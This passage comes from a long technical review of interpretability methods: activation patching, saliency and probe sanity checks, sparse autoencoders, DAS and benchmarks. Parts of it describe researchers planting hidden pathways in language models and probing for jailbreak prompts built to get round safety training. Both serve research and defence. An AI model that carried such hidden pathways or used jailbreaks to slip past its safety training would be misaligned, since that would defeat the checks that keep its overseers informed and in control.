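The two maps have nearly the same IIA, although one diverges more than four times as much as the other. Maps trained with the new loss also did better when tested on classes outside their training set. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence was associated with higher IIA on these unfamiliar classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation. But the effect was small. At the fitted slope, reducing the distance by 0.025 corresponds to a gain of less than one percentage point.

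The loss requires natural inputs with the right combination of values, and the researchers had to generate extra inputs for the language model. They tested the modified version only in simple settings, and it reduces both harmless and harmful divergence. They also say that reducing divergence isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways.

The target can be a problem, because an average of natural activations may not be natural. In the ReLU circuit, the average for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the circuit doesn't classify as A. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found a similar problem with steering in straight lines. Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a loop, so a straight line from one day to another cuts across the middle, and steering along it made the model's answers jump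 between days that aren't neighbours. Steering along a curve fitted to the natural activations moved the answers through the days in order. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on activations to help keep steering within the natural range.

Staying within that range doesn't solve every problem with patching. Suppose the output is the product of two components, both 1 on one input and both 0 on another. Patching the first component from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but patching it from 0 to 1 changes nothing, because the other component is still 0. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call this difference an *interaction effect* in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, and prove that its possible size grows with the distance between the two inputs' activations. Both sets of activations are natural, so the counterfactual latent loss isn't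 designed to reduce the distance between them.

### Finding the harmful cases

Grant and colleagues had no general method for distinguishing harmful from harmless divergence. To test possible methods, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before. The researchers could switch the pathways off after a successful patch to check whether the success had depended on them.

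In one task, the model continued "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen measured how often a patch that succeeded through a planted pathway was further from natural activations than a patch that succeeded without one. The rate would be 50% if distance were uninformative. It was 21% to 46% for two common distance measures, so the misleading patches tended to be closer to natural activations. A plausible reason is that a small change can switch the pronoun through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often requires a larger change.

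This undermines distance from natural activations as a warning sign. The library *reward-lens* (2026) flags distant patches, then labels them harmful if they also have a large effect. But a patch that works through the normal mechanism should have a large effect too. The library's documentation also credits Grant and colleagues with showing that a non-trivial share of large patching effects are spurious, but they didn't measure that share.

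Liu and Chen's own test forces each neuron in later layers back into the range it has on natural inputs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, the test ranked misleading successes above genuine ones 82% to 100% of the time. When every neuron stayed in range but their combination was unnatural, it did so only 39% to 70% of the time in the three larger models.

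The experiments also show that methods can share a fault without being equally prone to its harmful form. DAS searches for whatever direction produces the right output, so it can find hidden pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on them. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, the figure was at most about 7%.

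Liu and Chen planted these hidden pathways, so the figures don't show how often such pathways matter in ordinary models. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful full patches, mean-difference patches and DAS patches depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was a version of DAS that they barred from using the strongest natural directions. When they excluded only a few directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of this version's successes on subject-verb agreement depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The low rates elsewhere are reassuring about individual neurons but less so about unnatural combinations of them, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that worked through such combinations.

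### The same divergence under different claims

In their conference presentation, Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming to have found *a* pathway that does something and claiming to have found *the* pathway. In the ReLU circuit, the patch in case 1 supports only the first claim, because activating the third unit produces class A but natural inputs never use that unit.

The distinction applies to all three methods. An SAE's divergence matters if someone runs the model on the reconstruction, sees that the model performs well, and concludes that it normally uses the SAE's directions. With mean-difference patching and DAS, a researcher can show that an intervention controls an answer without showing that the model usually produces the answer that way.

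Claims about control can also be wrong. The patched circuit outputs A when the context signal is 0 and C when it is 1, so a claim that the patch reliably produces class A would be false, even if it made no claim about the mechanism.

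## Control experiments with random networks and random labels

Grant and colleagues looked for one fault in several methods. Researchers have also adapted null controls, which run a method where there is nothing to find, from one method to another. They first used the best-known control on saliency maps, which are feature attributions drawn over an image. Related controls exist for probes, distributed alignment search (DAS) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but they randomise different things, so a bad result doesn't always mean the same thing.

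### Saliency maps of random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran two tests on image classifiers. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and recomputed the saliency map at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network's accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both tests.

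| Method | Map after the weights were randomised |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | changed |
| GradCAM, which marks regions using the last convolutional layer | changed |
| Guided backpropagation | did not change |
| Guided GradCAM | did not change |
| Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients | looked similar, but with scrambled signs |

Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided-backpropagation map, so it has the fault of the second even though GradCAM passes.

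A four-pixel image illustrates the result in the last row. Suppose the pixels have brightness (0, 0, 3, 5), so the object fills the last two. The gradients are (2, −1, 1, −2) for the trained network and (−1, 1, −2, 1) for the random one. Gradient-times-input then gives (0, 0, 3, −10) and (0, 0, −6, 5). If we display only the size of each score, both maps show a bright object on a blank background. With the signs included, each object pixel counts for the class in one map and against it in the other. Adebayo and colleagues likewise found that the maps stayed similar when they compared absolute values, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

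"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. The two were often strikingly similar, most of all for guided backpropagation. A map that neatly outlines a bird can therefore look convincing even if it contains no information about the classifier.

### What else can cause a failure

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the images may be the reason a method produces similar maps for trained and random networks. A handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its picture, so a random network may respond mostly to the digit too. Even a perfect method could then produce similar maps for both networks.

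To avoid this, they designed tasks where the correct map differs from what a random network would highlight. In one task, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network, but only the espresso for a network trained on the task. It did as well as the plain gradient on all the tasks they designed.

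So guided backpropagation doesn't ignore the network in general. But on ordinary ImageNet pictures, its maps barely differ between a trained network and a random one, so a narrower criticism still holds. The new tasks also don't rule out the fault that Sixt and colleagues found, in which later layers lose their influence on the map. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that could differ in every layer, so the early layers alone may account for the differences between the maps.

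Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to how the test measures change. Researchers often compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard score for how alike two images look, where a low score counts as a pass. One factor in SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and we ignore $C$, a covariance of 0.8 gives 0.8 and a covariance of zero gives 0. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero. A method that never looked at the network and just drew random dots would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look rather like noise, which helps them pass.

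Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the weights above them are random. When the more active group raises the next neuron's input, the less active group raises it by more only about 3% of the time.

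Guided backpropagation even beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients in an occlusion test, which blurs the regions a map ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. Blurred images are unnatural, which weakens the test, but the result shows that occlusion and randomisation tests measure different things. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the network at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also cite Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, who found that integrated gradients pass once researchers keep the signs. Anyone who applies the 2018 finding to a related method therefore has to check the images, the treatment of signs and the similarity measure as well as the formula.

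### Random labels for probes

The main worry with probes is that the probe learns the task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed a control that keeps the network unchanged and randomises the labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how this works for part-of-speech tagging. Each word in the vocabulary is given a random tag, and the whole dataset is relabelled to match, so "walk" might become an adverb everywhere it appears. A probe can learn these labels by memorising words, but knowledge of grammar won't help.

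*Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose two probes both get 95% of the real tags right, but one learns 60% of the random tags and the other 85%. Their selectivities are 35 and 10 percentage points. The second probe's success is weaker evidence about the network, because it could have memorised much of the real task too. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging.

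Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That is reasonable if "encode" means only that a simple probe can read the property from the activations. High selectivity doesn't show that training produced this encoding, because the control task doesn't change the network.

The random labels also have to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.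 All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The gap averaged 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

A control score also needs to be compared sensibly with the score on real data. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted the properties of concepts from BERT's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input. For one list of 541 concepts, the score was 0.25 with real properties and 0.10 with shuffled ones. On all three of their lists, the shuffled score was less than half the real one, although they describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones.

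In their other control, they replaced each concept's true category with a random one, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. This result looks more damaging, but the other properties were still correct, so we wouldn't expect a large drop. The range of scores is also narrow, because even predicting the list from itself scores only 0.27.

### When the probe is a language model

Control tasks rest on the assumption that the random labels can come only from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this after an experiment that used a language model as the probe. The model got 74.48% of the random part-of-speech tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. One difficulty with the assumption is that activations that identify a word also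 determine any label attached to it, random or not.

Some newer methods use a language model to translate another model's activations into sentences, but the translator may supply the answer itself. Suppose the activations record only that a text is about France, and we ask which capital city they represent. The translator can answer "Paris" from its own general knowledge. Powerful probes drew the same criticism because they had enough computing power to work out the answer themselves.

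The usual control is much less useful here, though. The translator's general knowledge doesn't help it guess random labels, so it could do badly on the control task and well on the real one. It would then look highly selective even if every answer on the real task came from that knowledge.

A better control would be to give the translator the original text without the activations and check whether its answers get worse. Another would be to use a model that researchers have edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A translator that reads the model's answer should reply "Rome", while one that relies on its own knowledge should reply "Paris". Even if the translator replies "Rome", that would not show that the model normally uses those activations.

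### Control tasks for DAS

DAS is trained to find directions that, when patched, produce the outputs an algorithm predicts. We can therefore train it on arbitrary outputs, just as we can train a probe on arbitrary labels. Aryaman Arora and colleagues applied control tasks to DAS in their 2024 benchmark, CausalGym.

The addition experiment in *Parasite Features* followed the same logic when it tested whether alignment maps could match an algorithm in which a carry adds 7. Sutter and colleagues used a different control. They fitted alignment maps to untrained networks, which randomises the network instead of the outputs.

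### SAEs trained on random networks

To test whether SAE scores depend on what a network has learned, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions:

- the model as it was before training
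- a version with new random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place

They also ran the trained model on noise, drawing a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

For each SAE, they sampled 100 directions and had a language model write a description of each one from examples of text that activated it. The language model then used the description to judge whether marked words in a passage had activated the direction. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for noise were near chance.

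The noise result helps explain the others. The score can fall, so the test measures something, but a network apparently doesn't need training to do well on it. Producing similar activations each time the same word appears may be enough. A direction that is active only on "dog" is easy to describe, and a random network can have such directions.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random models when they counted the distinct words that activated each direction. Directions in later layers of the trained model responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random models tended to keep responding to only one or a few. The description score mostly doesn't reflect this difference.

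The result also has limits. Random networks scored lower among the smaller Pythia models. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found that description scores separated trained from random one-layer models, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues a clear advantage for trained networks on chess. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs on trained models find nothing of interest. They suggest that an SAE may describe a random network correctly, since such a network still does simple computation.

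### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE's *decoder* contains the directions it uses to rebuild the activations, and its *encoder* computes how active each direction is. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, they trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

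These are the results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 directions active at a time:

| SAE | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one direction | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

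Descriptions of the directions were also nearly as accurate for the SAE that stayed near its random start (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match trained SAEs on interpretability, prediction and editing.

That claim is too strong. The close matches come from different random SAEs: the one with the frozen decoder does best at prediction, and the one with the nearly frozen decoder does best at editing. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on prediction and 20 of 30 on editing. It was better in all 30 on variance explained.

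The frozen decoder's editing score of 0.554 is also close to what an edit that did nothing would get. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would get about 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, which averages to 0.5. In a later layer of the same model, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52, including the fully trained ones, so we can learn almost nothing from that layer about which SAE is better.

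The nearly frozen decoder matches the trained SAE at editing, but it isn't very random. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a useful one could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, which is high in a space where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.681 and the prediction score to 0.637. Both are still well above 0.5, which supports the broader point that an SAE can do fairly well on these measures without finding the directions the model uses. With 73,728 directions to choose from, some will track a given concept by chance.

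They also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. This is more direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct data well without finding the right directions, although the artificial directions were active independently of one another, which real ones often aren't.

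### The claim each control tests

Korznikov et al. and Heap et al. both compare trained SAEs with something random, but someone could accept one result and reject the other. If an SAE scores just as well on an untrained network, the score doesn't show that the network learned anything. A trained network may have learned a great deal even if a deliberately weakened SAE scores just as well on it, but then the score doesn't show that the SAE found what the network learned.

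| What is random | What stays the same | Claim in doubt if the score stays high |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | the method and the inputs | training produced the structure |
| The labels given to a probe | the network and the inputs | the probe read the property instead of memorising examples |
| Part of the SAE | the network and the inputs | the SAE found the network's own directions |
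| The outputs DAS has to produce | the network and the inputs | the network follows the proposed algorithm |

Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders or crosscoders, and don't claim that the gaps would be the same for them. Part of the criticism still applies. A researcher who scores a transcoder's directions only by how well descriptions predict their activity can't conclude from that score that the transcoder found the steps in the model's computation. It is unclear how well a frozen transcoder would score, because it has to predict a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input.

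Researchers who use crosscoders to find concepts that two models share need a separate control. They could pair a trained model with a randomised copy and run both on the same text. If the crosscoder still found many shared directions, those directions might be shared only because of the words in the text.

### A test against many random networks

Comparing a trained network with one random network leaves open how much random networks vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the method on $B$ randomised networks and calculating

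$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

Suppose we use 99 random networks and three of them score at least as high as the trained one. Then p = (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so it would have a 4% chance of being in the top four. The 1 in the numerator is for the trained network itself. Without it, a researcher who tried only five random networks would report p = 0 if the trained network outscored them all.

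The test is valid for any number of random networks, but it can't give strong evidence with too few. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 networks.

The paper applies the test to linear probes on the language model BERT, using 100 random networks. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones in any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers can fail the test even if they contain this information, because random layers also preserve a word's identity, which often reveals its part of speech.

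A third experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised everything between them and the layer under study. A probe could explain about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. By the end of the model, the trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. The control made it possible to estimate how much the layers add to what the embeddings contain, which is more specific than finding that the model represents geography.

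A true null result still has up to a 5% chance of passing at the usual threshold, even when the randomisation includes all the weights, so the paper overstates the guarantee when it says that no false discoveries can then remain. Twelve independent tests, one for each of BERT's layers, would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 12, to about 0.004, which requires at least 239 random networks to reach. A trivial difference can also have a small p-value if the random scores are close together, so researchers need to report the size of the difference too.

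### Choosing what to randomise and what to score

Some kinds of randomisation can't affect a given method's results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomly rotating the activations as a control that takes little compute. This makes sense for a claim about individual neurons, because a rotation mixes them. It is useless for an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives exactly the same accuracy.

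A fully random network is too easy a control for patching. It can't complete sentences with the right name, so almost any patch that works in the trained model will do better there than in the random one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda used a better control, randomising a single MLP and leaving the rest of GPT-2 trained.

The score needs as much thought. For attribution, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests measuring how well the attributions correlate with the real effects of interventions. This solves the problem that Binder and colleagues found with SSIM, since a map of random dots wouldn't predict those effects. But it can give the worst possible result to a method that is exactly right. Suppose the network is linear, so its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The gradient gives those weights exactly, whether they are trained or random, and correctly predicts the effect of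 nudging each input. All 99 random networks then tie with the trained one, so p = (1 + 99)/100 = 1.

The arithmetic is correct, but the test checks whether the score is specific to the trained network, and a faithful method should describe random networks faithfully too. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the maps themselves, which change when the weights change. A high score for an SAE on a random network undermines the use of that score as evidence of learned concepts, but not the claim that the SAE describes its network accurately.

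Because the result depends so much on these choices, a researcher could keep trying controls until one gave the answer they wanted. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, want researchers to frame hypotheses with concrete null and alternative outcomes. In an SAE study, a researcher could state in advance that the control will keep the trained embeddings and randomise the other layers, that the score will be the range of words each direction responds to, and that a gap of at least a specified size will count as evidence of learning.

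## Benchmarks that compare related methods

Researchers use benchmarks to find out whether a related method would have done better, which a null control can't show. A benchmark tests several methods on the same task and data, with the same metric. If SAE features do worse than plain neurons, the difference can't be due to the neurons having an easier task or a more lenient metric.

A benchmark usually can't show why a method did badly. The cause may be the method's basic design, its settings, or how someone chose among its outputs. A related method may share only one of these, so we need to know which was responsible before we extend the criticism to it.

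### Neurons, SAE features and learned directions

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares ways of locating a variable inside a language model. One task uses multiple-choice science questions to test the hypothesis that the model computes the position of the correct answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D and the fourth is correct, while the source question labels them J to M and the second is correct. Copying only the position from the source into the base should make the model answer B, while copying the answer letter should make it answer K. Another task uses facts about cities, where swapping a city's continent should change the model's answer about the continent but not about the language.

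Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its own directions for these swaps. Three other methods start from ready-made units and learn a *mask*, which selects the units to swap. The units are neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or the features of public SAEs, as researchers call an SAE's directions. The simplest baseline swaps all the activations. These are the percentages of correct swaps, averaged across layers:

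| What is swapped | Answer position, Gemma-2 2B | Answer position, Llama-3.1 8B | Continent, Gemma-2 2B | Continent, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 76 | 74 | 75 | 75 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 69 | 66 | 68 |
| Selected principal components | 64 | 72 | 63 | 62 |
| Selected SAE features | 54 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| All activations | 43 | 47 | 48 | 53 |

DAS had an advantage, since it is the only method here that builds its directions to maximise the score. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is fairer, because the same kind of mask selects both. SAE features had a lower average than neurons in all 16 comparisons that included both, sometimes by only one or two points.

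The ranking also depends on whether we average scores across layers or take the best layer. For the answer letter in science questions, DAS averaged 88% on Gemma and swapping everything averaged 63%. In the best layer, swapping everything reached 100% and DAS reached 94%.

These scores don't show why SAE features did worse than neurons. The SAEs may lack directions for these variables, or the mask may have failed to find them among many thousands of features. *MIB* also didn't search exhaustively for the best settings. Researchers could test these explanations by adding the directions DAS found to the SAE's features and retraining the mask. If the score rose, the SAE was probably missing useful directions. If it stayed low, the selection procedure would be the more likely cause, and anyone who selected a transcoder's features the same way could expect the same problem.

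*MIB* also reports a puzzling case in which an exact method did worse than estimates of it. To find the connections a model uses for a task, researchers can patch each connection and measure the effect exactly, or estimate the effect from gradients, which takes far less compute. The benchmark scores the resulting circuits by how far their behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. On a name-completion task, exact patching scored 0.02 on GPT-2, about the same as the estimates. On Qwen-2.5, exact patching scored 0.49, the two main estimates scored 0.15 and 0.02, and random circuits scored 0.72.

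*MIB* suggests two reasons why the exact method could do worse than its approximations. The exact method is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and it measures one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The second reason can't explain the gap by itself, because the approximations also treat connections one at a time. Running the approximations on the same small number of examples would test the first reason.

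When a benchmark scores related methods with the same metric, a weakness in that metric can also affect all of their results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition using *MIB*, entries that used non-linear functions during training did substantially better at locating variables. This may be real progress, but the score is mostly interchange intervention accuracy. Flexible maps can score well on that measure for algorithms that the model doesn't use, as *Parasite Features* showed with invented carry digits.

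### Transcoders against SAEs

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained both methods on the same MLPs, with the same data and the same number of active features. They had a language model describe about 500 features from each method, then tested how accurately the descriptions predicted when those features were active. They also put each method's output back into the original model and measured how much worse it became at predicting text.

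They included a *skip transcoder*, which adds a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output. On Pythia-160M, with 32 features active at a time, the results were:

| | Accuracy of descriptions | Increase in the model's prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 70.2% | 1.10 |
| Transcoder | 78.7% | 1.23 |
| Skip transcoder | 80.9% | 0.73 |

The plain transcoder had better descriptions than the SAE but degraded the model more. The skip transcoder did best on both measures, and did so again on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. However, some of its output comes from the linear path, which no feature describes, and Paulo and colleagues left studying that path to later work. The description score also has a problem, since Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on untrained networks can score well on it.

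Transcoders share at least one fault with SAEs. Paulo and colleagues found that transcoders can show just as much feature absorption, although the measurements were noisy. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one covers the case, as when a "starts with L" feature doesn't activate on "lion". Paulo and colleagues point out that a transcoder only changes what the features have to predict, which doesn't fix inefficiencies in how training finds them.

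The comparison couldn't cover other faults because existing benchmarks for unlearning and concept erasure need features that hold all the information at one point in the residual stream, and a transcoder on an MLP isn't meant to provide such features.

### Steering and the choice of features

To steer with an SAE, researchers hold one of its features at a chosen strength while the model writes. *AxBench* (2025) tested whether this and other methods could make a model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings $f$, $i$ and $c$:

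$$\frac{3}{1/f+1/i+1/c}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than a set of simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

This score depends heavily on the strength. Suppose one feature works best at 150 and another at 450. At 300, the first might turn the text into gibberish and the second might have no visible effect. Both would score 0, although each could score 2 at its own best strength. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) addresses a similar problem in comparing SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders and other related methods. Because the same nominal strength can have different effects under different methods, it compares them at strengths that shift the model's output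 probabilities equally.

The choice of feature matters too. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov reported much better results after choosing features by their effect on the model's output as well as by the text that activates them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed several things at once:

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
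|---|---|---|
| Names for features | descriptions from the website Neuronpedia | tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange |
| Features tested | ones with existing descriptions | the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag on each forum |
| Strength | one value for all features | a separate value for each feature |
| SAE | many features active at a time | about 10 active at a time |

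To match a feature with a tag such as "baseball", they tested how well the share of each post on which the feature was active predicted the tag. They also dropped features with a low output score, the measure proposed by Arad and colleagues. On Gemma 2 9B, SAE steering then still trailed prompting but came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model's weights.

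Jørgensen and Hansen tested which changes mattered. Using sparser SAEs made little difference, and the output score helped only modestly. But the features they selected steered better than random ones even with their old Neuronpedia descriptions, so selecting features explained part of the gain.

Easier concepts probably explain another part of the improvement, because prompting also improved with the new tags. This weakens the comparison with LoRA, whose score comes from AxBench's original concepts and might also have been higher on the new ones. The selection also changes what is tested. Jørgensen and Hansen showed that some features steer well towards the concepts that match them best, but someone who wants a particular concept may find that no feature matches it.

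In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain why choosing features by their activity can go wrong. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that one discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd changed the activations much less but raised the probability to 0.403.

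There is a proof that, without further assumptions about the model, no statistic calculated only from activations and outputs on ordinary prompts can determine the effect of an intervention. Ordinary prompts change the activations only in some directions, so two models can have the same activations and outputs on every such prompt but respond differently when an intervention changes the activations in a new direction. Gradients provide the missing information. When Guo and colleagues switched off single features, gradients correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for predictions based on correlations.

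*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that none of the selection methods it tested steadily improved steering as researchers added more of the top-ranked features. Beyond some number, extra features brought no gain or made steering worse.

So the poor SAE results in AxBench show that a common way of using SAEs worked badly, but not that SAEs lack useful directions for steering. The criticism still applies to anyone who uses SAEs that way, even though a better way exists. The theorem doesn't depend on how training produced the features, so the warning about choosing features by their activity also applies to transcoders and crosscoders. The theorem shows only that features chosen this way aren't guaranteed to steer well, which is compatible with Jørgensen and Hansen's finding that many of them did.

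A defender of any method could blame its failures on poor use and keep trying new settings until one worked. This defense is convincing only if someone shows that a specific change fixes the problem on new examples, and gives the rival methods the same chance to improve. Jørgensen and Hansen showed that their change worked on forums and a layer that they hadn't used for tuning, but their comparison didn't give LoRA an equal chance to improve.

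### DeepMind's decision to do less work on SAEs

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team was giving SAE research lower priority. They had looked for a task useful in its own right and chosen detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, and the final test used jailbreaks that weren't in the probes' training data.

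An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and one that used about 20 features could fit it but did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers had expected the SAE probes to cope better with new jailbreaks, because they thought a probe that used only a few features would ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

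To find the cause, the team also trained linear probes on the SAE's rebuilt activations, which removes the choice of features from the comparison. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, and 0.048 lower for new kinds. The SAE had evidently lost some relevant information, so a poor choice of features can't fully explain this failure.

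Smith and colleagues said that these results alone wouldn't have changed their plans. They also cited negative results on unlearning, the steering results from AxBench, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which reported broadly similar results from tests of SAE probes across many datasets. One failure might only mean that the task was unsuitable, but they argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find compelling cases where SAEs beat simpler methods.

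They were also pessimistic about transcoders and crosscoders, which they hadn't tested but thought unlikely to transform the field any time soon. They didn't extend this pessimism to linear probes, which also look for directions in the activations, because the probes had done so well. They also kept SAEs for exploring data. SAE features had revealed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, a flaw that a probe could have exploited.

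Some evidence supported including transcoders. Paulo and colleagues had found that skip transcoders and SAEs do about equally well when a probe uses only a few features, so a transcoder might well have done poorly at detecting harmful intent too. But researchers also use transcoders to trace the steps of a computation, and results on probing, unlearning and steering don't test that. The team's reasoning was good enough for deciding how to spend its own time, but not for claiming that transcoders are bad at tracing computations.

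The team said it might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on their core problems. The evidence since then is mixed. *MIB* found that SAEs had no advantage over neurons, and Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs come close to trained ones on some measures. Jørgensen and Hansen improved steering with SAEs, but not enough to match prompting. Google still released another collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2, later in 2025.

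### Massive activations in SAEs and crosscoders

Researchers can test whether a related method has a suspected fault instead of assuming it does. Delisle and Tan (2026) did this in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* for a problem that begins in the language model. Many models produce a few enormous activation values, which influence what attention heads attend to. These values can cause one direction to account for 70–99.9% of all the variation in a layer.

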